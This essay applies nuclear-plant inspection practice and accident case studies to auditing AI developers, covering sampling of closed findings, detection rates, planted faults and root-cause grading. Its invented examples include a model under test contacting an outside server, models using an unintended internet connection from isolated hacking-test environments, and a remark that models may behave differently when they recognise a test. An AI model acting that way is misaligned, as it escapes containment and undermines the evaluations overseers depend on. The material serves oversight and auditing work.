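Under procedure 71152, NRC inspectors choose issues by risk. They use the plant's risk analysis, reports on the condition of its equipment, earlier inspection reports and the knowledge of colleagues who have worked at the site. They also try to cover all seven of the agency's safety areas, which range from preventing the events that start accidents to protecting the plant against sabotage.

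Several of the inspectors' warning signs would also work at an AI developer. Repeated work orders for the same equipment suggest that repairs are not lasting, and the equivalent at a developer is a ticket that engineers keep reopening. A decision to use a defective part "as is" resembles a finding that a manager closed by accepting the risk. Inspectors also notice when a department reports no problems of its own, since its staff may have set too high a threshold for reporting. A research team that never appears in a developer's action tracker deserves a visit for the same reason.

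The team inspection normally covers the years since the last one. For selected issues, especially problems that grow with age, inspectors search the plant's records going back at least five years. NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026) requires the team to identify these issues in its report.

Five years is longer than any AI model stays in use, and a young developer may not have records that old. But some problems build up across many models, such as accounts left active after a project ends or temporary security exceptions that nobody withdraws. The assessor should search for these as far back as the records go.

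### The 2026 changes to the inspections

In 2026 the NRC shifted effort from its large team inspection to smaller follow-ups of single issues, and reduced the total effort. The table compares three versions of the procedure: the one issued in October 2023, the first 2026 revision, and the one in force since 1 September. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, gives the figures for the first 2026 revision.

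| | 2023 version | First 2026 revision | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth follow-ups per year | 4 to 8 | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 |
| Hours per year for follow-ups | About 74 at a site with two reactors | 90 to 110 | 90 to 110 |
| Team inspection | About 250 hours every two years | 105 to 121 hours every three years | 64 to 81 hours every three years |
| Team inspection, averaged per year | About 125 hours | 35 to 40 hours | 21 to 27 hours |

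The minimum number of follow-ups rose from four to seven, while the yearly hours for the team inspection fell by about four-fifths. The only reason given in the revision history for the September cut is that the inspection now lasts one week. Two inspectors working 40 hours each would total 80 hours, close to the top of the range.

NRC inspectors no longer have to carry out a dedicated review of a plant's own audits. *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2022) required the inspection team to reach a conclusion on the plant's audits and self-assessments, and to say whether the plant had dealt with the issues they identified. The 2026 guidance requires only a conclusion on the corrective action programme, the system in which a plant records and fixes its problems. Inspectors may now choose audits as the subject of an annual follow-up, and Obadina and Siwy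 list audits among the optional samples. Evaluating audits is still one of the procedure's stated objectives, and inspectors can use audit reports in their six-monthly search for trends. But they can complete the required number of follow-ups without examining any audit in depth. The NRC made this review optional in the same year that the FDA gained access to device makers' audit reports.

The staff had wanted to go further and drop the routine team inspection. King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, set out their case in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, which proposed cutting the NRC's direct inspection hours by 38 percent overall. Under a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order, the agency had to make oversight more efficient and less burdensome. The staff argued that the plants' record justified the cut. Events that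 could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years, and since 2020 reactors had shut down unexpectedly about half as often as in the programme's first five years.

For the team inspection, the staff looked at ten years of findings. Inspectors had made 972 findings under procedure 71152, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were White, the NRC's label for low safety significance, one step above the Green label that most findings receive. None of the twelve came from the team inspection. King proposed moving the team inspection's work into the annual follow-ups and keeping a team in reserve for plants that raised concerns. He also listed drawbacks to the wider cuts, including that inspectors might miss some hidden problems and notice early signs of decline later.

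The five commissioners who head the NRC did not accept the proposal in full. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell objected that the count of White findings misrepresented the purpose of the team inspection, which is to judge whether a plant's system for finding and fixing problems works. A working system should catch problems before they become serious. He also pointed out that another change in the same package raises the threshold for recording a finding in an NRC report. More problems will now appear only in the plant's own records, so he thought it more important for inspectors from outside the site to look at those records.

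Marzano feared that the combined changes could turn a proactive process into a reactive one (*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, 2026). Wright argued that a visiting team brings a fresh perspective that the plant's resident inspectors would not bring (*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Crowell accepted that the team inspection had taken on too many subjects over the years and that the review of audits might move to the annual follow-ups. All three voted to keep a smaller team inspection every three years. The decision of 25 March, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), followed that option, with two fewer inspectors and a scope limited to corrective action programmes.

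The critics are more convincing about the twelve White findings. A team would produce few serious findings whether it caught weaknesses early or caught nothing. King does not say how many of the other 960 findings came from the team, or what would have happened without them. His figures on plant safety are stronger evidence for a general reduction, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the inspections.

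An assessor of an AI developer should not treat the new hours as a benchmark. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, who see the equipment and staff daily, and it has 25 years of comparable safety data. An assessor who visits a developer once a year has neither daily access nor that data, and needs to spend more time on the records and systems.

### Forward and backward tracing

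Forward tracing follows a finding from the auditor's first note to the system that was supposed to change. Backward tracing starts with an incident and works back to the audits that should have caught its cause.

An example of a forward trace comes from the invented developer's secure network. In March of last year, a tester moved a dummy file out of the network, which should have been impossible. The trace has four stops.

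1. The auditor's raw note gives the date and the machine that the tester used, and rates the problem as high in severity.
2. The tracker's change history shows that the head of infrastructure lowered the rating to medium in April and twice postponed the due date.
3. The closure evidence is a screenshot from June of a new firewall rule that blocks transfers from that machine.
4. The assessor asks the tester to repeat the transfer. It fails from the original machine but succeeds from another that engineers added in August.

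The first three records would have satisfied an assessor who just read documents. Only the repeated test shows that files can still leave the network. The developer's own auditors would have missed this because the head of infrastructure had by then replaced the checklist item that required the test.

Forward tracing can start only from problems somebody wrote down, so it misses any that went unrecorded. The NRC therefore also works backward from failures. When important equipment has failed, inspectors review the plant's analysis of earlier trends and ask whether its staff should have been able to find and correct the problem before the failure.

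In one incident at the invented developer, a model under test contacted an outside server. The assessor starts with the incident log and identifies the control that should have prevented the contact, a rule blocking outgoing connections. The audit plans for the previous two years include no audit of the test environments. However, the engineers' ticket system contains a warning, filed eight months before the incident, that one environment allowed such connections. A team leader had closed the ticket with the comment "intended", and the warning never reached an auditor.

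Developers usually have far fewer serious incidents than findings, so an assessor can often trace every incident. For the invented developer, the assessor should trace all five incidents backward. Tracing all 60 closed findings would take much longer, so the assessor needs a sample of those.

### How many findings to sample

Suppose that six of the 60 closed findings are still unfixed, and that the assessor draws seven at random, the same number as the NRC's yearly minimum of follow-ups. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The six unfixed findings could be any of C(60, 6) possible groups. The assessor misses them all if the whole group lies among the 53 findings left out of the sample, and there are C(53, 6) such groups. The probability is therefore

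C(53, 6) / C(60, 6) = 22,957,480 / 50,063,860 ≈ 0.46.

If a tenth of the closures were false, an assessor who traced seven findings would still have a 46 percent chance of finding all seven in order. That chance falls to 5.5 percent with a sample of 22 and 4.6 percent with 23, so the assessor needs to trace 23 findings to bring it below 5 percent. The sample size needed depends heavily on how many findings remain unfixed.

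| Unfixed findings among the 60 | Chance that a random 7 miss them all | Random sample needed to bring that below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 58 |
| 3 | 68% | 38 |
| 6 | 46% | 23 |
| 12 | 19% | 12 |

The total number of findings matters much less. If a developer had closed 600 findings and 60 of them were unfixed, a sample of 28 would be enough. A large developer therefore cannot argue that its long list makes sampling impractical.

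A clean sample of 23 would have been unlikely if there had been six or more false closures, but it could easily miss five or fewer, so it does not prove that everything is fixed. This assumes that the assessor recognises every unfixed finding in the sample. If the assessor reads only the closure evidence and recognises half of them, the chance of a clean result with six unfixed findings rises from under 5 percent to about 27 percent. Testing the system, as in the dummy file example, can therefore matter as much as taking a larger sample.

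The NRC budgets at least 90 hours for seven follow-ups, or about 13 hours each. At that rate, tracing 23 findings would take about 300 hours. The assessor can save time by checking only whether the problem still exists for most of the sampled findings, and leaving a full review of the cause for the most serious.

The calculation does not work for findings chosen by risk, because it requires every finding to have the same chance of selection. If the assessor picks the seven most dangerous of the 60 findings, the other 53 have no chance of selection, and the assessor cannot tell from the seven how well the developer handled the rest. The rest could be much worse if the developer took special care over the dangerous findings, or better if the dangerous findings were the hardest to fix.

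Choosing the sample by risk lets the assessor directly examine the problems that could do the most harm. One problem wrongly marked as closed may matter more if it concerns the theft of model weights than five that concern out-of-date documents, and a random sample of seven would probably miss it. The NRC's inspectors use their samples this way, to help them judge a plant's programme rather than to estimate the percentage of problems that remain unfixed.

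An assessor can combine the two methods. If eight of the 60 closed findings are of high severity, the assessor traces all eight and then draws 20 at random from the other 52. If all six unfixed findings are among those 52, the chance of missing every one is 4.5 percent. The assessor has then traced every high-severity finding and can also draw a conclusion about the other 52, as long as the two groups are reported separately.

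The assessor should draw the random sample personally, after the developer has handed over the full list of findings, and should name each finding only when ready to trace it. Staff who had a week's notice could fix the sampled findings and leave the others.

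## Testing whether the audit could have found a problem

An assessor can trace what happened to the problems an auditor recorded. If the auditor recorded none, the assessor has to work out whether the controls were sound or the auditor could not have detected a fault.

GS Yuasa, which made the lithium-ion batteries for Boeing's 787-8, inspected every battery, partly with a CT scanner, for stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings. It rejected fewer than 1 percent. In January 2013, batteries failed on two of the aircraft nine days apart, one of them in flight. Investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too coarse to show debris or wrinkles. When they took apart batteries already in service, they found numerous defects.

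*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the scans as an example of probative blindness. A safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people more confidence in safety than its power to reveal problems justifies. Somebody must have carried out the activity, people must have expected to learn from it, and it must have left the decision-makers' beliefs unchanged. A safety poster doesn't qualify, because nobody expects it to show whether a plant is safe. The term applies to a particular use of a technique, so a CT scan at a finer resolution might have been informative.

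A good inspection of a sound battery may also barely change anyone's beliefs. Rae and Alexander avoided this difficulty by counting only activities that accident reports had linked to a cause of the accident. An assessor cannot wait for an accident, so they have to ask what the auditor would have seen if there had been a fault.

The paper suggests seven conditions that encourage blindness, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe, a shift of attention from safety to compliance, and a lack of time or money to fix any problems found. The evidence comes from four disasters with no comparison group, and Rae and Alexander offer the conditions as cautious hypotheses. Some of these conditions are easy to check at a developer. If the auditor examined a model's safeguards two days before its release, the assessor can ask what would have happened to the release date if the safeguards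 had failed.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose auditors examine 100 developers, 20 of which have a serious fault. If the auditors detect 10 percent of these faults, they find two and give the other 98 developers a clean result, although 18 of them (about 18 percent) have a serious fault. If the auditors detect 80 percent, they find 16 and clear 84 developers, of which four (about 5 percent) have a serious fault.

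More generally, let p be the chance of a serious fault before the audit, and d the chance that the auditor detects it if it exists. If the auditor never reports a serious fault that isn't there, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

| Chance that the auditor detects a serious fault | Chance of a fault after a clean audit, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
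|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% |

The starting figure is a judgement based on, for example, past incidents and how new the system is. A developer will probably choose a lower figure than its assessor, but they can still agree on how much evidence the audit provides, because a clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − d whatever the starting figure.

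Several clean audits are worth more than one only if the auditors gathered separate evidence. If the initial chance of a serious fault is 20 percent and each audit would detect 80 percent of such faults, one clean audit reduces that chance to about 5 percent, and three independent clean audits reduce it to about 0.2 percent. If the second and third auditors just accept the first one's evidence, the chance stays at about 5 percent.

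The reviews of the 787 battery were closer to the second situation. GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that the failure would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the subsystem containing the batteries, relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing reviewed that work, the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's, and neither found the mistake. The safety assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both battery failures happened within the first 52,000 flight hours. An AI developer's board could likewise receive clean reports from an internal auditor, an external auditor and a certifier who had all read the same test log.

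### When staff explain a bad result away

An auditor can also detect a fault and then explain it away. In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested the cement seal at the bottom of a well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure rose again, fluid was probably leaking in. It rose in three consecutive tests. The crew decided this was because pressure around the pipe was squeezing it, and ran a different test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the seal, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died.

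Rae and Alexander call the practice of repeating an unfavourable test until it gives a favourable result "double dipping". Suppose an audit test catches a faulty filter 70 percent of the time, and the team may try up to three times and keep the first pass. If the attempts are independent, a faulty filter fails all three only 34 percent of the time (0.7³). If the filter had a 20 percent chance of being faulty before testing, a pass lowers that chance to 14 percent, compared with 7 percent if the team had run the test only once.

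The assessor should therefore count the attempts in the raw records. There can be a good reason to repeat a test, such as a server crash, but staff tend to examine bad news more critically than good news. The assessor should therefore also ask whether the team would have thrown out a pass for the same reason. If the server also crashed during several passing runs and nobody repeated those, the crash was probably not the real reason for repeating the failed test.

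### What accident investigators say about audits

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, studied 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, meaning claims by the investigators about what could have happened but did not. A typical one might be that an auditor should have examined a certain alarm. From these they identified nine ways in which audits had failed, and sorted them into four categories:

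- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- They did not deal adequately with known problems that were getting worse.
- The audits did not help people to manage problems effectively, which led to confusion about the audits' purpose and scope.
- Auditors did not concentrate on the critical hazards. Some attended to paperwork more than to operations, and some missed a threat while praising the site's performance.

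Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently". It is the hardest for a board to notice, because a favourable report looks the same whether the auditor missed the main hazard or checked it properly.

Rae and Alexander describe an example of audits with a confused purpose. Four people died between October 2009 and February 2010 while installing insulation under an Australian government programme. Auditors inspected fewer than 1 percent of installations in the programme's first phase. They were mainly looking for fraud, so they gave priority to checking paperwork, and a dangerous installation with an honest invoice would have passed.

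Accident investigators write with hindsight, which weakens this evidence. Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, call this the retrospective fallacy. Investigators know the outcome, so a warning may look obvious to them even if it was one of hundreds that people faced at the time. The sample also contains only accidents. Le Coze and Dupré cite an observation that the background conditions found before disasters would apply to any modern organisation. Auditors may concentrate on paperwork just as often at sites that never have an accident, so the 44 reports cannot show that better audits would have prevented these accidents. Andrew Rae co-wrote both this study and the one on probative blindness, so the two are not fully independent. An assessor can still use the four categories as a list of things to check.

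### Buncefield

Hindsight matters less in the case of the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, because anyone who looked at the equipment or asked the staff would have found some of the faults. On 11 December 2005, a tank overflowed while filling with petrol. More than 250,000 litres escaped and the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. The tank had a gauge with three alarms, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow.

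The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* report gives the findings of the two UK regulators that investigated, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but staff had not recorded this in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. They tested the switch periodically and then left the lever unsecured, so the switch could be out of action after a successful test, and an auditor who read the test records would have seen nothing wrong.

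Independent auditors had audited the site's systems for filling tanks. In *The process safety audit*, a paper on auditing at chemical and oil sites, Allford quotes the HSE's conclusion that these audits focused on "whether a system was in place". They did not test how good the systems were or, most importantly, check whether staff used them and whether they worked. Allford also quotes a similar criticism from the panel that reviewed BP's US refineries after the 2005 Texas City disaster, which found that BP's audits had mainly verified compliance and checked that the required management systems existed.

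At Buncefield, an auditor could have asked the supervisors how often the gauge stuck and compared their answers with the defect log. This required no special insight, since one supervisor had already asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. The missing padlock was harder to spot because nobody on the site understood what it was for. But an auditor who asked to see the switch work after a routine test, instead of during one, might have found that it did not.

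### How the NRC judges identification

The NRC's criteria for identification cover the reporting of minor problems and missed chances to notice them. Under the criteria, staff should also promptly tell the control room about problems that affect safety systems, and the plant should look for patterns among minor problems before they become serious.

The procedure also lists signs that a plant falls short. A single failure to record a significant problem is enough. For less serious problems, inspectors look for repeated cases where staff knew about a problem and did not record it. Another sign is that inspectors have found several trends that the plant missed.

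The most useful sign for grading an audit is a mismatch between its results and what inspectors have seen, on this visit or earlier ones. An assessor of an AI developer can check whether the auditor had already reported each fault the assessor notices, without first deciding whether the auditor's method was good.

An assessor can disagree with the internal auditor even though the auditor made no mistake. Suppose the auditor reported in May that managers had approved every account with access to the model weights, and in September the assessor finds five unapproved accounts. Four were created over the summer and one in February. Only the February account counts against the auditor. The other four suggest that the control is weak, but the auditor could not have found them in May. Agreement between the two is good evidence for the audit only if the assessor looked somewhere the auditor had not.

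### Departments that report nothing

Before the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, a NASA calculation gave a 99 percent chance that no foam would break off a certain part of the fuel tank. It counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no foam loss, although on many flights nobody had observed or recorded the condition of that part. It also left out several known losses. A later review estimated a 10 percent chance of foam loss from that part per flight. Foam from that part struck Columbia's wing during launch in 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

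An assessor makes the same mistake by treating a department with no recorded problems as a department with no problems. The NRC's procedure lists several reasons why staff may not report problems. The threshold for reporting may be too high, staff may fear retaliation, or they may be so overworked that they avoid anything that would create more work. They may also have stopped reporting problems because managers did nothing about earlier reports.

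Interviews can help to distinguish a department that has few problems from one where staff don't report them. The NRC has a list of suggested questions, some of which would suit an AI developer with little change.

| Question, adapted from the NRC's list | Answer that suggests problems go unrecorded |
|---|---|
| Is it worth your time to record a problem? | "Nothing happens when I do." |
| Do you hear back afterwards? | "I never found out what they did about the last one." |
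| Do you have informal ways to get a problem fixed? | "I message the engineer, and she fixes it." |
| Does a supervisor have to approve the entry? | "Yes, and he prefers to sort things out within the team." |
| How do managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule? | "They ask why nobody raised it sooner." |

An informal fix is easy to overlook because it sounds like good teamwork. The engineer repairs the fault, but the auditor never learns that the same fault has occurred six times.

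The NRC tells its inspectors to interview mostly people who are not supervisors, from different departments and with different lengths of service. Inspectors can also interview contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months. In group interviews, everyone should be at the same supervisory level. Inspectors then compare what they hear with the plant's own surveys of its safety culture. According to Allford, interviews are normal practice in the European process industry too, and all but one of the large multinationals in a survey used them.

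Staff who are afraid to report a problem may also be afraid to tell an assessor about it, and in a research team of four, a manager could easily guess who had spoken. The assessor can get firmer evidence by asking each person to describe the last safety problem they noticed and looking for it in the developer's records. If eight people describe eight different problems and the records contain only two of them, the department is probably not recording most of its problems, even if all eight say they feel free to speak up.

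### Repeating part of the audit

Interviews and comparisons with the assessor's own observations can suggest that an auditor is missing problems, but the assessor needs a more direct test to estimate how many. The simplest is to repeat part of the audit.

The assessor chooses some items from the checklist, preferably ones that test whether a control works, and gives them to people who have not seen the auditor's results. These people should repeat the checks with as little warning as possible. One company in Allford's survey audits at 24 hours' notice. If they find a fault during the repeat checks, the assessor uses system logs to determine whether it existed at the time of the original audit.

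The assessor should repeat some checks exactly as the auditor did them. A different result may mean that the auditor was careless or recorded a check that never took place. Other checks need a different method, because the original method could miss the same problem again. A second CT scan of a battery at the same resolution, for example, would miss the same defects. If the auditor read the configuration file to confirm that monitoring was switched on, the assessor could run a forbidden command and see whether an alert arrives.

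Using people from outside the company also helps. *Identifying Root Causes in Auditing*, a paper on industrial plants, describes sites where staff no longer notice problems that are obvious to outsiders, such as a long backlog of open items. An internal auditor who has seen the same backlog for years may not notice it either.

### Planting known faults

Repeating a check can show that the auditor missed something, but the assessor still doesn't know how many faults there were to find. The assessor can instead test the auditor by planting a known number of faults, much as the auditor in the invented access review tested the managers by opening unapproved accounts.

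Before the audit, the assessor might plant ten faults across several hazards. These could include an unapproved account that can open only a dummy file, a gap in a test server's logs, an expired security exception, or a fictitious evaluation result with a number that does not match the raw data. A member of the board committee approves the list and keeps a sealed copy. One engineer outside the audited teams knows how to remove each fault if it starts to cause harm. After the audit, the assessor removes all the faults and checks that every control works again, because the routine tests at Buncefield could leave the switch disabled.

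If the auditor finds eight of the ten, the estimated detection rate is 80 percent, and a clean audit would reduce a 20 percent chance of a serious fault to about 5 percent. Because ten is a small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent, so the chance of a serious fault after a clean audit could be from about 1 to 12 percent.

The average detection rate can also hide a type of fault that the auditor tends to miss. If both missed faults were in evaluation results and the auditor found all the others, the detection rate for faults in evaluation results may be close to zero, and the assessor should not apply the 80 percent figure to that type of fault.

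Tests with planted faults will usually overstate how well an auditor finds real ones. People plant the faults they can think of, and an auditor is likely to have thought of those too. Real faults also have time to become part of the routine, which makes them harder to notice than a planted fault such as a new account with an odd name. Schuett's warning that a model may behave differently in use than in a laboratory test applies here as well, especially if the model can recognise a test.

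### Comparing two lists

The assessor can also estimate the number of missed faults without planting any. The auditor and the assessor search the same systems separately and then compare their findings. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals live in an area.

Suppose that the auditor finds 12 faults and the assessor finds 10, and that four appear on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different faults. The auditor found four of the assessor's 10, or 40 percent. If the auditor also found 40 percent of all the faults, then the 12 on the auditor's list are 40 percent of the total, which gives

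12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

About 12 faults (30 − 18) are therefore still undiscovered. The estimated total of 30 is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 40 with three shared faults and 24 with five.

The method assumes that the two searches cover the same systems over the same period, and that no faults appear or disappear between them. Every item on the lists must be a real fault, and the assessor must recognise when two differently worded findings describe the same one. If the assessor misses a match, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The searches must also be independent. If the assessor reads the auditor's list first, the overlap will probably be too large and the estimate too low. If the assessor deliberately searches where the auditor did not, the estimate will be too high.

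The assumption most likely to fail is that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 40 faults, 10 easy to find and 30 hard, and the searches turn out as follows.

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Found by the auditor | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Found by the assessor | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Found by both | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 20 | 22 |

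The assessor sees the same 12, 10 and four as before and again estimates 30 faults, with 12 missed by both. In fact both searchers missed 22, including 20 that are hard to find. Both tend to find the easy faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Shared habits have the same effect. Allford describes auditors who concentrate on questions that revealed weaknesses at other sites, or on whatever stands out most. If the assessor trained at the same firm as the auditor, they may well look in the same places.

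The estimate doesn't include faults that neither searcher could have found, for example because neither had access to a contractor's servers. If the searches were otherwise sound, the assessor should treat 12 as a probable minimum for the number of missed faults. The assessor should also report which systems neither search could reach.

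## Grading the analysis of findings

Once an auditor has found a fault, somebody has to work out how serious it is, why it arose, where else it exists and whether it belongs to a pattern. The repair depends on the answers. If that person concludes that one wrong setting caused the fault, the engineers will probably correct only that setting.

### What an analysis should contain

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the auditor compares what should be the case (the criteria) with what the auditor saw (the condition). If they differ, the auditor works with management to identify the root causes where possible and determines the potential effects. The auditor then judges the finding's significance from the likelihood and impact of the risk, and prioritizes it accordingly.

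The criterion in the invented access review was that managers review every account that can read the weights, and the condition was that they had missed six. The auditor also recorded the cause, but not the potential effect, which was that somebody could copy the weights through an account nobody was watching.

The Institute also requires the chief audit executive to tell the board and senior management about themes that run through several audits, such as a shared root cause. For example, if three departments each have one minor finding about an expired permission, the findings together may show that nobody at the company is responsible for withdrawing permissions.

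Auditors need managers' help to find causes because managers know their own controls best, but a manager may prefer a cause that lies in another department. The assessor can check for this by giving the evidence for a finding to someone who has not read the analysis and seeing whether that person names the same cause. This check is based on another of the Institute's requirements, that the auditor's information should let a competent person repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

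Under the NRC's evaluation criteria, a nuclear plant should match its effort on each problem to the problem's actual or potential consequences, and the solution should address the causes and the extent of condition (where else the problem exists). For the most serious problems, a single wrong rating or failure to evaluate the root cause is a warning sign. For lesser problems, inspectors look for repeated cases of staff misjudging the priority, naming the wrong cause or skipping a required search for other affected places.

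Inspectors also check for the extent of cause, meaning the other problems that the same cause may have produced. They accept that some evaluations cannot determine a cause, but they treat it as a warning sign if staff repeatedly ignore the plant's own rules for such cases. An AI developer can therefore also honestly record "cause unknown", provided that it keeps looking or adds some protection in the meantime.

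### One finding in three versions

A second invented developer tests its models' hacking skills in 14 isolated environments. The environments must not have internet access, because a model with access could attack real computers during a test. In March, an auditor sends a request from environment 7 to an outside website and gets a reply. The developer could analyze this finding in one of three ways.

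The first version reads: "Firewall misconfigured. Setting corrected the same day. Severity: low."

In the second version, the staff also ask why no one noticed the open connection. They learn that an engineer opened it in October to install software and forgot to close it. A program that runs weekly should have detected this, but it checks the template engineers use to build the environments, not the settings in use. The firewall sent alerts to a mailbox that nobody had read since July. The logs show that two models used the connection 31 times, always to download software. The staff rate the finding as high because either model could have attacked a real system.

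In the third version, the staff also try to connect from the other 13 environments and succeed from two. Two contractors use copies of the same template, and one has the same fault. The unread mailbox also contains alerts about the storage system for the model weights. The staff then ask why the internal auditors passed environment 7 in December, when the connection was already open. The auditors had accepted the weekly program's report as evidence and had relied on similar reports for four other checklist items. Finally, the staff review the previous year's 20 temporary exceptions to security rules and find that nine stayed open past their end dates.

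| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is it? | "Low", with no reasons | High, based on five months of logs | High at the developer; unknown at the contractor, which kept no logs |
| Why did it arise? | Restates the finding | A forgotten exception, a faulty check and unread alerts | The same causes, and auditors who trusted the faulty check |
| Where else does it apply? | Not examined | Not examined | Two more environments, one contractor, the alerts about the weights and four checklist items |
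| Is there a pattern? | Not examined | Not examined | Nine of 20 exceptions overran |
| Grade | Poor | Partial | Good |

The first analysis is poor even though the engineers acted quickly. "Misconfigured" means only that the setting was wrong, which the auditor's test had already shown. Nobody read the logs before rating the finding low, so the rating is a guess. The next engineer who installs software could leave the connection open again.

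The second analysis identifies real causes, and would deserve a good grade if the developer had only one environment and no contractors. If the engineers change the weekly program to test the live settings, it will soon detect the other two open environments. But it will not detect the fault at the contractor, nobody will read the old alerts about the weights, and the auditors will keep trusting other programs in the same way.

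The third analysis gets its grade because it covers what the second missed, with little extra work. Trying a connection from 13 environments might take an hour. The analysis also means the auditors have to reconsider their own work. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, if a final report contained a significant error, the chief audit executive must promptly send the correction to everyone who received the report. The board therefore needs to know that December's clean result for environment 7 was wrong.

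Some findings need less work than this. An out-of-date telephone number on a contact list may need only a correction and a quick look at the other numbers. The NRC expects the depth of an evaluation to match the significance of the problem. Matching depth to significance gives staff a reason to rate problems low, since a low rating can excuse them from the other questions.

### Davis-Besse

For years, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant recorded many signs of corrosion but explained each one separately. Cooling water containing boric acid was leaking through a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel, and the acid ate through more than six inches of carbon steel. When workers found the cavity in March 2002, only a thin stainless steel liner was holding back the pressure at that spot, which it was not designed to do.

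According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, staff found boric acid on the reactor's lid during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000. In 1996 and 1998 they attributed it to earlier leaks from flanges above the lid. But they had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only minor leakage in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. Some deposits were rust-brown, which staff took as a sign of age when they should have recognised it as a sign that steel was corroding.

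There were other signs elsewhere in the reactor building. From November 1998, staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times. They normally changed the filters on the radiation monitors once a month, but now sometimes had to change them daily. In 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide on the filters and concluded that it had probably come from a very small steam leak. The plant moved the sampling points, installed air filters and got the NRC's permission to run with fewer leak detectors working. None of three internal reports on the monitors, whose purpose was to detect leaks, considered that they might have detected one.

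The plant was also slow to look for the same fault elsewhere. In 1998, boric acid completely dissolved one nut on a valve and most of another. When a second valve leaked that December, staff planned to deal only with the visible leak. They checked the valve's fasteners only after an NRC inspector prompted them, and found another leak around three-quarters of a joint. The plant later trained technical staff to recognize red or brown deposits as a sign of corrosion. Some of the people who tried to clean the lid in 2000 had not attended the training, and some who had attended did not understand this point.

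The task force found significant problems that the plant had classified as routine. It also criticised the plant's quality auditors, who praised the cleaning of the lid in 2000 as thorough even though some of the acid was still there. The auditors had relied on a written problem report and had not watched the work, inspected the lid or viewed the video recordings.

The NRC's own inspectors made similar mistakes. They discussed the leakage in five consecutive reports in 1999, and noted in the last that the source of the corrosion products was still unknown. The task force found no later inspection of the plant's efforts to locate it. The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits on the lid in spring 2000, but did not follow up or tell his supervisor. When inspectors prepared their 2001 review of how the plant found and fixed problems, they read summaries of the records about the deposits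 and chose other issues to examine. The agency regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and the regional office was busy with other plants.

The task force had the benefit of hindsight, and it acknowledged that inspectors could learn little about the lid from many of the symptoms when they considered them one at a time. But no one needed hindsight to see that the flange explanation was weak, because the plant's own inspections had already contradicted it.

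An assessor can test a proposed cause in the same way, by asking what else should be true if it is correct. If leaking flanges had caused the deposits, the deposits should have stopped growing when the flanges stopped leaking. If a forgotten exception opened environment 7 to outside connections in October, the logs should show none before then.

Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One recommendation was to give inspectors guidance on assessing long-standing problems, repairs spread over several years and postponed modifications. In its 2003 revision of procedure 71152, the NRC scheduled the new reviews of long-standing problems every two years and added similar reviews of lessons from other plants.

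Passages in the current procedure marked with the Davis-Besse code also direct inspectors to repeated or related problems that staff recorded outside the main corrective action programme, for example in lists of repeat repairs. The use of lessons from other plants has since become an optional subject for an annual follow-up. Inspectors who look for trends must ask whether findings have similar causes and whether those causes are a separate concern, rather than simply add the findings together.

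An AI developer may have an equivalent of the radiation filters, such as a monitoring process that engineers restart every morning. The assessor can ask which tasks staff repeat more often than they did a year ago, and whether anybody knows why.

### One root cause or several

Some safety science researchers object to the idea of a root cause. In their literature review *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) cite earlier work that lists the belief in discoverable root causes among the myths of safety management. They reject the idea that an accident is a chain in which every effect has an identifiable cause. In a complex system, many parts interact, and what people see depends on their position in it. On this view, naming a single cause is a choice the investigator makes.

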